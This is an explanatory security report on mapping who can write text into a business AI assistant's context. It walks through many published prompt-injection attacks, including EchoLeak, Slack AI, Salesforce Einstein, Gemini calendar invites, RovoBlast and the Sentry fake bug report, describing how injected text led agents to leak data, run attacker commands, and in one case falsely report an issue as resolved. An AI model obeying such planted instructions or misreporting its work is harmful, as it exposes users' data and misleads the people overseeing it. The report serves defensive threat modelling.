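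The calculation needs separate sources for each tenant, even when their data sits in the same database table. If the team entered "ticket bodies" as one source for the whole product, every tenant's shoppers would wrongly appear to write to every other tenant's context, and the result would be useless. If the code does copy text from one tenant's source into another's, the calculation should include that copy.

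### When copying should add a writer

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call a record of authorship "no-laundering" if every author of the material that went into a document also counts as an author of the document. Without this condition, a trusted employee can copy an attacker's text into a new file and the record will show only the employee's name. The calculation above produces the smallest writer sets that satisfy the condition. *Conflux* tracks who wrote each document while an agent is running, whereas a threat model has to cover everyone who could write to it.

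Under a related rule from the 1970s, Kenneth Biba's low-water-mark rule, reading less trustworthy data lowers a program's trust level to that of the data. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt keep a set of names instead of a single level. This suits a multi-tenant product better because the retailer's administrator and another tenant's could have the same level, but each has authority only in their own company.

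If the retailer turns off automatic publishing, outsiders can get text into five of the nine segments. If the help desk instead asks an employee to approve each article with one click, the count should stay at six, because someone who skims a long summary may miss a harmful sentence. It is less clear whether the original writer should still count after a person carefully rewrites the text, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave the general question to future work. The case is easier when the copy can't hold a sentence. For example, shoppers can change the number of open tickets on a dashboard, but they can't put an instruction in it.

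Real products copy text in this way. A Slack workflow can have a model summarise public channels and store the summary in a canvas, a shared document that stays in the workspace for as long as the organisation's retention settings allow. The canvas then contains text derived from everyone who posted in those channels. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a design in which each user has a private context, all users have a shared one, and the agent decides what to write into the shared context. The agent can therefore copy one user's words into text it later reads when working for another user.

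A model can also create new routes into its context if its tools can write to a source it reads. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined the software that assembles context for twelve agents, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. They reported 282 sources through which text could gain a higher-ranking role or last longer than it should. For example, a tool result could get an agent to write to a memory file, which the software would load with more authority in the next session. Most of these agents run on one person's computer and can edit files freely, so the count doesn't carry over to a help desk. But the copying table still needs a row for everything the assistant can write to through a tool. The help-desk assistant can send email, and an email to the retailer's own support address becomes a ticket. Everyone whose text the assistant reads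 therefore counts as a writer of ticket bodies.

If the team misses a route, the result will be wrong with no visible sign of the error. The safety proof in *Conflux* assumes an accurate record of every input that influences the model, and the paper states that it doesn't derive that record. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the security company LaunchSafe, found that every defence it surveyed under-specified how to label inputs. It adds that in one of them, Microsoft's FIDES, text that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. The help-desk inventory should have the opposite default and list "anyone" as a possible writer until somebody traces the field.

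### The employee's own message

Narisetty and colleagues say that all labelling schemes simplify by trusting the user's own message. They do the same, but warn that pasted text can make this assumption wrong. Some links can also fill in a message for the user.

The assumption has a second problem even when an employee types every word. A personal assistant works for its user, who owns the data and bears any loss. In a business product, the retailer sets rules that some employees would like to get around. Suppose a trainee can approve refunds of up to $50, but the assistant can issue up to $200. The trainee could word a request so that the assistant ignores the policy and refunds a friend's order. The trainee might also get the refund by falsely claiming that a manager had approved it.

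How much this matters depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. The trainee gains nothing by misleading the model if the application checks every refund against the trainee's own limit, but gains $150 of refund authority if the assistant acts through an account that all employees share. Shared access is common in tools built for teams. In Claude Tag, administrators attach connectors to a channel instead of to the person who asks, so a member may be able to request work through a service they couldn't use on their own.

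Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat trust as relative to an action, and that seems the right way to fill in segment 3. The employee can legitimately ask questions about tickets and request refunds within a personal limit. The team should treat a typed message that asks for anything beyond that as a possible attack.

### Colleagues who write for someone with more access

A user who injects text through their own message starts with only the access their own session has. A colleague can reach more by leaving text where someone with wider access will ask the assistant to read it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrated this in August 2024 with Slack AI, a feature that answered questions from a company's Slack messages. PromptArmor sells security reviews of other companies' AI products.

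In the demonstration, the victim kept an API key in a private channel that nobody else could open. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with themselves as the only member and posted instructions there. Other people would see the channel only if they searched for it.

When the victim later asked Slack AI for the key, its search retrieved messages from both channels, including the public one that the victim had never joined. The model followed the attacker's instructions and showed a false error message with a link to sign in again, placing the victim's key in the link's URL. If the victim clicked the link, the key would be sent to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't need to know the key or ask Slack AI anything.

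The answer was also hard to trace. Slack AI cited the victim's private channel but not the attacker's message, which didn't appear on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, the assistant showed a phishing link when the victim asked about another person's messages, but this time the citation pointed to the attacker's channel.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient and explained that every member of a workspace can search messages in its public channels, adding, "This is intended behavior." Slack was responding to PromptArmor's first video, in which, by Slack's account, the information the user asked for was itself in a public channel. But the reply dealt only with who could read a message. Every read permission in the demonstration worked as designed, since the victim was entitled to open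 both the public message and the privately stored key. Slack didn't address the fact that any member of the workspace could write to the part of the victim's context that came from public channels. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) released a patch the same day. Slack said an attacker with an existing account could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the company didn't directly confirm that it had patched the issue PromptArmor described, though its notice referred to a researcher's post from that day.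 The demonstrated attack needs an insider and a click, but neither is rare in a large company, and an outsider with a stolen password could act as the insider.

Slack has since added what it calls guardrails. Its guide lists URL filtering against phishing, "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and content filters that by default try to block prompt attacks. URL filtering most directly addresses the link in PromptArmor's demonstration. The guide doesn't explain how the context engineering works or whether it takes account of who wrote a message, and it gives no success rates.

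A list of writers made in August 2024 would now be badly out of date, because more people can write text that the assistant reads. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began using uploaded files, so a member could bring in an outsider's instructions by uploading a PDF. PromptArmor thought this attack highly likely to work but hadn't tested it. Salesforce (2026), which owns Slack, made a rebuilt Slackbot generally available in January 2026, and it can now do research across a company's internal data and the web. ITPro's *The AI-enabled Slackbot is now generally available* reported that Slack was also making it an MCP client, which would let it connect to other apps and agents.

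A second demonstration is closer to the fictional help desk. AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for business software, created a ServiceNow user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an AI agent to work on that ticket, the agent brought in a second agent, which copied text from a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role.

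By default, the agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the session, not the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. AppOmni says the attack works only when an agent's tools can act without human approval. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation.

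The help-desk team should add a column to the inventory for the most powerful person whose session reads each source, so they can compare that reader with the people who can write to the source. A ticket that only trainees open is less attractive to an attacker than one that goes to the finance manager, even if the same people can write to both.

### Administrators and the instructions everyone shares

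An administrator's instructions automatically enter every employee's session. In the help desk, a line in segment 2 could tell the assistant to copy an outside address on every email, and employees might never see it.

Text written by administrators is a risk even though they are trusted, because permission to change settings may not include permission to read everything. Suppose the retailer's legal team keeps its tickets closed to administrators. An administrator could still write an instruction that the assistant follows in a lawyer's session, where the assistant can open those tickets. The administrator would then be like the attacker in the Slack case, but with a much better place to put the text.

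In current products, one edit can affect many users. A Slack administrator can turn on a Slackbot skill for everyone in the company, and later changes to it apply immediately. Administrators can also set the content filters to "None", which removes the filter for prompt attacks but leaves the other guardrails in place. In Claude Tag, an administrator can write a sentence that pre-approves an action, and the agent's permission checker will no longer stop that action. Every channel beneath that setting inherits the rule. Anthropic advises administrators to keep such rules narrow.

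People other than administrators can sometimes edit these instructions. Slack's owners can give ordinary members a "Skill Manager" role, and Slack doesn't notify members when they receive it. Claude Tag has custom instructions for the organisation, the workspace and the channel. Unless an administrator restricts it, anyone in a channel who belongs to the customer's Claude organisation can edit that channel's instructions. Those instructions take precedence over the agent's saved memory in the channel. A threat model that records these as "administrator's instructions" would leave out most of the people who can write them.

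A label such as "system prompt" can mislead in the same way. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24764* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own devices. When a user connected it to Slack, the software could put a channel's topic and description into the system prompt, so anyone who could edit the topic could write to the system prompt. CERT.hr rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and version 2026.2.3 fixed it. For each instruction segment, the help-desk team should look up which permission controls each field the template inserts.

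### The vendor's staff and the model provider

The vendor's engineers write the system prompt, and a change to it reaches every tenant's sessions. If the prompt is in the code repository, its writers are the people who can merge changes. Some teams keep prompts in a database and edit them through a web page, so that product managers can adjust the wording without a software release. Everyone with access to that page is then a writer, possibly without a second person checking their edits. Anyone who can switch a tenant to an experimental prompt also counts as a writer.

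Support staff are easier to miss because a support engineer may sign in as the retailer's administrator and change the instructions to fix a customer's problem. The log may then show only the administrator's name, which hides that vendor staff can write to segment 2 and anything else the administrator can edit. The vendor can fix this by logging both the account and the person using it. Scripts that import or repair customer data need the same logging because they can write to fields that no screen exposes.

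Vendor staff can also be the readers an attacker most wants to reach. Suppose the vendor gives its support team an assistant that searches tickets from every tenant. A shopper's complaint to the retailer may then enter a session that can access hundreds of other companies' data. The vendor needs a separate inventory for this internal tool, even if it shares a model and much of its code with the retailer's assistant.

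The published cases above began with customers' accounts, not vendor employees, so they don't measure how often vendor staff abuse this access. Vendor staff belong in the inventory because what they write can reach many tenants. The model provider belongs there for the same reason. It can change the model or the text it adds to each request, and the vendor has no permission setting to prevent that. The vendor can limit the provider by contract and rerun its tests when the model changes.

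## Text written by people outside the customer's organisation

Outsiders can write to eight of the twelve help-desk segments without breaking into anything, because a help desk exists to take messages from strangers. Most business products have similar openings, although their designers think of them as ways to receive orders, arrange meetings or share documents.

| Input | What the outsider needs | When the assistant reads the text | Whose permissions apply |
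|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | The form's address | When an employee asks about the new record or a list that includes it | The employee who asks |
| Support ticket | The contact form or support email address | When someone works on the ticket, possibly in another department | The person working on it |
| Email to an employee | The employee's email address | When the employee asks something that their mail might answer | The mailbox's owner |
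| Calendar invitation | The employee's email address | When the employee asks about their schedule | The calendar's owner |
| Shared file | The employee's email address | When the employee asks about the file, or a search retrieves it | The person who received the file |
| Message to an unattended agent | The agent's email address or chat page | On arrival | The agent's own account |
| Pre-filled link | A click from an employee who is signed in | Immediately | The person who clicks |
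| Browser extension | An extension in the employee's browser | Whenever the assistant's page is open | The person signed in |

An outsider who submits a ticket rarely knows who will read it or when, but doesn't need to. The ticket can stay in the database until someone with the right permissions asks the assistant about it.

### Tickets, shared files and unattended agents

These inputs are easy to find. Researchers at the security company Zenity presented attacks on business assistants at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. In their summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*, they report using web searches to find hundreds of public forms that create customer records in Salesforce and hundreds of mailboxes that automatically open tickets in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker.

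Those mailboxes let a stranger's email reach people who never deal with customers. In one demonstration, a developer used the AI coding tool Cursor on a Jira ticket created from an outside attacker's support request. Cursor then collected credentials from the developer's computer and sent them to the attacker. Cursor's makers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources of trusted content, but the developer had good reason to regard Jira as an internal system.

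An attacker can also use a ticket to retrieve stolen data. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarises a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider filed a support ticket, an employee used an AI tool on it, and the tool put internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The ServiceNow attack described earlier got data out the same way, but its attacker had an account. In the help desk, every shopper can read the replies on their own ticket, so the assistant can leak data in a reply without contacting an unfamiliar address.

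Shared files are easy to mistake for the employee's own because they appear among the employee's documents. Zenity's researchers shared a Google document containing hidden text with someone who had connected Google Drive to ChatGPT. *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that a request to summarise a meeting was enough to bring the hidden text into ChatGPT's context. ChatGPT then searched the victim's Drive for API keys and sent them out. An inventory that records this source as "the employee's files" misidentifies who can write to it, since anyone who knows the employee's email address can share a file with them.

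Some agents answer outsiders with no employee present. Zenity's researchers found more than 3,500 agents on the internet built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and got an agent in a customer-service demonstration to disclose the company's entire customer database. The agent's own permissions limit what an outsider can obtain this way, and they may be broader than any single employee's.

### Salesforce Einstein and planted customer records

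Einstein is the assistant in Salesforce's customer-record software. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes how anyone who finds a company's public support form or support email address can put text into Einstein's context. Salesforce can turn a message sent to either into a support ticket, which it calls a case, without asking the sender to sign in.

The researchers put their instructions in the case's subject line, which holds at most 255 characters. The attack needed more text than that, so they submitted four cases, each containing part of the instructions. Einstein retrieved all four together.

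An employee asked Einstein for open cases and then asked what the first one was about. Salesforce had made planted text difficult to exploit by using ordinary code to display search results, so the model didn't process them when they arrived. But the results stayed in the conversation, and the model processed them when the employee asked the follow-up question. Einstein also displayed only the first three records, so the planted cases could be in the context without appearing on screen.

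The action was to change the email address of every customer contact. Einstein couldn't do this by default, but an administrator could add the ability with two clicks.

No data had to leave the system during the session, because the messages the company later sent to its customers went to the attacker's server. The Decoder also reports that each new address encoded the original one, so the attacker could tell whom a message was meant for.

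According to Zenity Labs' undated write-up, the attack still works, but SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* quotes Salesforce as saying that it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025. The write-up may be older than the fix. Salesforce's statement covers only this attack, not every instruction that a stranger might put in a subject line.

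The demonstration shows that someone without an account could change a company's records through an employee's routine question, provided an administrator had added a suitable action. It doesn't measure how many companies had both the public form and the action. It also gives the help-desk team a reason not to rely on length limits, because ticket search returns several subject lines at once and a shopper can open as many tickets as they like.

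ForcedLeak, a separate attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents, came through a sales enquiry form. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that the form's description field holds 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for instructions. When an employee asked about the enquiry, the agent could place customers' email addresses in a link to an image. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of permitted sites, but the list still included an expired domain.

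### EchoLeak and inbound email

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security found it in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) work through the attack in *EchoLeak*, using Aim's account. The attacker needed only an employee's email address and had no access to Copilot or the employer's files.

The injected instructions were in the body of an email to an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, but it missed these, which were worded as a normal request to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about something such as a project, Copilot's search retrieved the email alongside internal material that the employee was entitled to see.

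The model then put the most sensitive details it could find into the web address of an image and included that image in its answer. It didn't mention the email, so the employee had no sign that an outsider had influenced the reply. Reddy and Gujral call the attack zero-click because the victim never clicks on anything, though the victim does have to ask Copilot a question.

The employee's software automatically requested the image, and the request contained the data. An engineer might have concluded that there was no outbound path, because Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Two further defences should have prevented the leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The software also refused to load images from unapproved sites, but the attacker got around that with a Microsoft Teams preview service, which was on the approved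 list and would fetch any address it was given.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

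EchoLeak shows that an email from a stranger could defeat three separate defences in a widely used commercial product. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, although the attack was a proof of concept.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, was even harder for a customer to notice. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions got the agent to find sensitive mail and visit the attacker's web address. Because that visit came from the service's computers, the victim's browser and their company's monitoring might have no record of it. This vulnerability has also since been fixed.

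### The Gemini calendar case

A calendar invitation includes a description, in which the sender can write anything. In January 2026 the security company Miggo described how anyone who could send the target an invitation could use its description against Google's Gemini assistant, as The Hacker News reported.

The target triggered the attack by asking Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar's event details, including the description the attacker had written. It then summarised the target's private meetings, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and gave the target a harmless reply.

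The stolen data left through the new event. Miggo said the attacker could see the event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", so the theft depended on how the target's organisation shared its calendars. Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

This case shows that data can also leak through the product's own features. Gemini didn't load an image or visit a website, so a filter on web addresses would not have caught the leak. The text was an attack because someone other than the user wrote it, but its content was unremarkable. Miggo pointed out that a user could plausibly have made the same request, and people do ask assistants to summarise their day and add events.

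### RovoBlast, Reprompt and the user's own message

The Einstein, EchoLeak and Gemini attacks all used material that the assistant looked up, whereas RovoBlast put a stranger's text in the chat box. Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, works across Jira, the document service Confluence and other connected products. Like many assistants, it accepts links that contain a question, so a button on a web page can open the chat with the question already filled in.

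Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that used a link to put text into Rovo. The source was the link, the writer was anyone who could get a signed-in employee to click it, and the reader was that employee, usually without knowing it. Rovo treated the text as the employee's own message, without warning them or asking for confirmation, and nothing marked the session as having started from a link.

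The attacker didn't need to know where the employee worked. The link had a place for the organisation's identifier, but if the attacker left it blank, Atlassian redirected the employee to their default organisation. In a multi-tenant product, that means one link can work against employees of many tenants.

Rovo then searched whatever the employee could access. Atlassian offers connectors to more than 50 platforms, so this could include Slack messages or Microsoft 365 files. To send the data out, Varonis used Rovo's research agent, which can browse arbitrary websites over several steps. The log looked like normal research by the employee.

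Atlassian has fixed the flaw. The security company Rescana (2026) dates the fix to 8 July, about a month before Varonis published its findings. In August, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described a different attack on Rovo, which used indirect injection and got around an organisation's web-search setting. Rescana listed what appears to be the flaw PromptArmor described as unresolved on 5 August. Fixing the link flaw therefore left at least one other way to inject text into Rovo's context.

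Varonis had reported the same kind of entry point seven months earlier in *Reprompt* (2026), where a link entered and submitted a message in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Copilot had some protection against leaks but applied it only to the first web request, so the researchers had Copilot make each request twice. Their server then sent further instructions based on each reply, so inspecting the original link wouldn't reveal what the attacker would eventually take. The exchange could continue after the victim closed the chat.

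| | Reprompt | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer assistant | Business assistant |
| What the victim did | Clicked one link | Clicked one link |
| Data in reach | The user's personal details, recent files and past conversations | Company data across Atlassian and connected services |
| Getting past safeguards | Repeated requests | Usually unnecessary |
| Outbound path | Requests to the attacker's server | The assistant's research agent |

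Microsoft fixed Reprompt, and Varonis wrote that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected by it. In June 2026, however, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a one-click attack on the business version that began with the same technique and could expose emails, meeting details and private files.

These cases show that a stranger can write the user's own message. Model providers publish rankings that give authority to a user's message but none to text in a retrieved document. A link can therefore give an outsider's words more weight than they would have in an email or a ticket. Labelling schemes that trust the whole user message would also trust the outsider's words.

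Suppose the help-desk vendor emails employees a button that opens the assistant with a request for a list of overdue tickets. If the application accepts any text in that link, segment 3 needs another row in the inventory, with "anyone" as the writer. The application can detect when a message came from a link, but it must record this before the text reaches the chat box, because afterwards the text looks the same as something the employee typed.

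### Browser extensions

A browser extension can write in the chat box without the user clicking anything. Gispan, a researcher at the browser-security company LayerX, explains that the box is usually part of the web page, so an extension that can run code on the page can read what is in the box, add a message and collect the answer.

LayerX built working demonstrations of attacks on ChatGPT and on Gemini in Google Workspace. The extension that targeted ChatGPT submitted a question, sent the answer elsewhere and hid what it had done. In Workspace, an extension could use Gemini's side panel even after the user had closed it, and query any email or document the user could open. In these cases, the person putting text into the model's context is the extension's developer, or someone who has taken over the extension.

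LayerX reports that 99% of business users have at least one browser extension and 53% have more than ten. An attacker needs a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser, so 99% is not the share of users under attack. Such an extension can already read the page in front of the user. The assistant makes it more dangerous by letting it search for material the user hasn't opened.

For the help desk, a browser extension is harder to deal with than a link. The application receives the message from the employee's browser, in the employee's session, and cannot reliably identify who wrote it. The retailer can control which extensions its staff install, and the vendor can limit what the assistant does with a message wrongly attributed to an employee.

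### Malicious use outside research

Attackers have begun to use some of these channels. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported on 7 October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as people. These emails are direct evidence of malicious intent, which a researcher's demonstration can't provide, but they don't establish that an assistant obeyed them or that anyone lost data.

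*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of preparation, which is weaker than evidence of a confirmed attack.

Pre-filled links have the clearest record of actual use, though that use was for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a message telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies wanted favourable recommendations rather than passwords, but they could write in a visitor's chat box in the same way Varonis demonstrated.

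### Vendors' own statements

Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. In the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 14 June 2025 also lists exploitation as "none". These statements are the best available evidence that EchoLeak caused no recorded theft. But they depend on what Microsoft could detect, and the attack used an ordinary email and a request through Microsoft's own service.

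Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that attackers rarely used prompt injection, and that it had recently added several layers of defence. Barracuda's discovery came fourteen months later, so Google's description of the threat may be out of date.

Along with announcing a fix, Salesforce called the security landscape for prompt injection "complex and evolving" and promised continued investment in controls. Zenity's researchers marked their ChatGPT and Copilot Studio attacks as fixed because the particular injections they had used no longer worked. But a shared file can still bring a stranger's text into ChatGPT, and the next attacker can word the injection differently.

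## Text from web pages, connected services and other AI agents

When a company's assistant searches the web, queries another company's service or hands work to a second agent, the text it gets back enters its context. The people who wrote that text don't have to send the company anything, and they may never have heard of it.

The help-desk assistant can't browse the web yet. Suppose the vendor adds web search so that employees can look up a manufacturer's care instructions for an oak table. Anyone who can publish a web page, or add a review or comment to someone else's page, could then put text into the assistant's context.

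### Injected text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues measured how often web pages already contain instructions for models in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They took about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Software searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Some of these could be tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling repeated text in groups, and kept those that functioned as instructions to a model.

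That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The paper's larger total of about 15,400 includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched those engines for the injection phrases, so the extra results can't be used to calculate a rate.

The researchers also worked out who had written each of the 12,075 injections:

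| Writer | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of hosted content, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users who post or comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections, partly because an operator can add the same text to thousands of pages with one change to a server. Users wrote under 2%, but their text appears on 81 of the 285 hosts. The help desk's inventory therefore needs separate rows for the manufacturer's care instructions and the customer reviews beneath them, even though they share an address. A single row for "the manufacturer's website" would hide the difference between text from the operator and text from users.

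Many of the writers had aims other than theft. In the combined set, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template asked only for random numbers. One site used 540 pages to tell models that it was the authority on a topic and that they should cite it.

A phrase search can find only the wordings on its list. It would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a normal request to its recipient. In the study, 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task outright, partly because of the phrases the researchers searched for. The count is therefore best read as a minimum for one recognisable style of injection.

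Google found that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Damianakis and Psounis. The percentage doesn't show how many injections there were. It also covers only malicious ones, whereas Khodayari and colleagues counted every instruction aimed at a model, including a site owner's attempt to keep AI systems away from its articles. The two figures therefore can't be combined to estimate how many malicious pages exist.

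Neither figure measures how often a model follows injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues tested this separately in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages supplied in four formats. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models given plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure probably helps because it lets the model distinguish a comment in the page's code from a product description, whereas plain text can run the two together.

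About 70% of the injections in the combined set were in parts of the response that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. A search tool that passes on only the visible text would not deliver these injections, so the vendor would need to check what its own tool extracts before applying any of these rates.

Even a low rate can matter in a product with many tenants. If a model obeys an injection with probability p each time it reads a page, the chance that at least one of n readings succeeds is

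1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2% and 1,000 sessions, the chance is 86%. The true figure could be much lower, because the formula assumes that the readings are independent, and a model that ignores a page once will probably ignore it again. It could also be higher, because the 0.2% comes from text already on the web and a summary-only task, and an attacker who knows the product can write text better suited to it.

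### What a connected service supplies

Connecting a service adds text from several writers to the model's context. The table below shows this for the help desk's connector to the shop, assuming the connector runs over MCP.

| Text | When it enters the context | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Before any call | Whoever runs the server | An explanation of how to look up an order |
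| Users' content in a tool result | After a call | The service's users and their customers | A shopper's delivery note |
| Operator's own content in a tool result | After a call | The service's staff or software | A notice that the refund period has ended |

A tool description tells the model what the tool does and when to use it, so the model needs it before making any call. The shop's tool descriptions are therefore in an employee's session even if the employee never mentions an order. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes among current threats an MCP server that looks legitimate but steals data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. This attack can work even if the model never calls the malicious tool, because the description can change how the model uses the other tools in the session.

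MCP tells applications to distrust tool descriptions from untrusted servers, but each application must decide which servers to trust, and the rule doesn't stop the descriptions from reaching the model. Applications usually send these descriptions to the model provider in the same part of the request as the vendor's own tool definitions, and Anthropic's servers build that part into the system prompt. A stranger's description can therefore appear beside the vendor's instructions, even though Damianakis and Psounis place it in the tier with no authority.

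Another weakness of approving a server is that the approval covers only the text somebody read that day. Suppose the retailer's administrator connects a parcel-tracking service in March after reading its tool descriptions. In June the service changes hands, and the new owner adds a line to one description that makes the model include each shopper's phone number in every tracking request. The application receives the new line the next time it fetches the descriptions. Nobody at the retailer has approved that line, but the settings page still shows the connector as approved.

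The 2025 versions of the MCP specification let a server notify the application that its list of tools has changed. But a server can change its tools without sending the notice, and an application that receives one may load the new text without asking anyone. A server can also send one description to the person reviewing it and another to everyone else. In a multi-tenant product, a single edit can reach every tenant that has turned on the connector. The inventory should list whoever currently controls the server as the writer, and the vendor should keep the approved text so that software can compare it with what arrives later.

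Many more parties can usually put text into tool results. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists places where injected text reaches coding agents, including code repositories, pull requests, change history, instruction files that the agent loads, and malicious MCP responses. The last item should also cover responses from non-malicious servers, which can contain text written by strangers, as happened with the tools that MCPSEC's researchers confirmed as vulnerable.

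The operator's own content is the easiest to trust too much. If the shop sends a notice that the refund period has ended, the assistant should usually take that into account. But the notice may arrive in the same result as a shopper's note, which the shopper can write to look like a notice from the shop.

### Error reports and logs

An attack on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps, used this kind of imitation. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key, called a DSN, that visitors' browsers use to submit reports. The key doesn't let anyone read reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026), Tenet Security, which specialises in AI agent security, describes what can happen when a coding agent reads those reports.

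The attacker copies the key from the website's code and submits a fake error report. The report contains a command formatted to look like Sentry's advice on resolving errors. Later, a developer asks an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, treats the attacker's command as Sentry's advice, and runs it on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. The command installs the attacker's software, which can collect passwords and access keys for other systems.

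The Hacker News (2026) adds that the attacker's text was in some field names as well as in the error message. Field names are easy to leave out of an inventory because engineers normally consider who could have written a field's value but assume that the service chose the field's name.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations that had working public keys and would have accepted a fake report, but the count doesn't show how many of their developers use a coding agent connected to Sentry. Tenet also reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests, though accounts of the sample differ. Tenet's summary refers to more than 100 agents that acted on a planted error, while The Hacker News describes tests against more than 100 organisations.

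Even allowing for that, 85% is far above the 8% peak for web pages, but the two tests used different models and tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly. Tenet could also tailor its text to one service's format and to a developer who had just asked for a fix. Running a suggested command was close to what the developer wanted, whereas random numbers would be out of place in a summary.

The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Such an instruction works only if the model can identify untrusted data, and the attacker had made the report look like Sentry's own text.

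On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific string, which an attacker could avoid by changing the wording. Sentry has a point about incoming reports, since real errors contain unpredictable text and come from strangers' browsers. Its position is weaker on what its MCP server sends out, because Sentry controls how that server presents its own advice and could separate it clearly from the text of a report. This would stop the report's text from looking like Sentry's advice, though a model might still follow it.

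In August, Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how the attack used the firewall from Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries much of their traffic. The firewall copies each request it blocks word for word into a log, so an attacker can write to the log by sending a request that is certain to be blocked. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent followed the planted instructions, redirected the company's web and email traffic to the attacker, and reported the issue as resolved.

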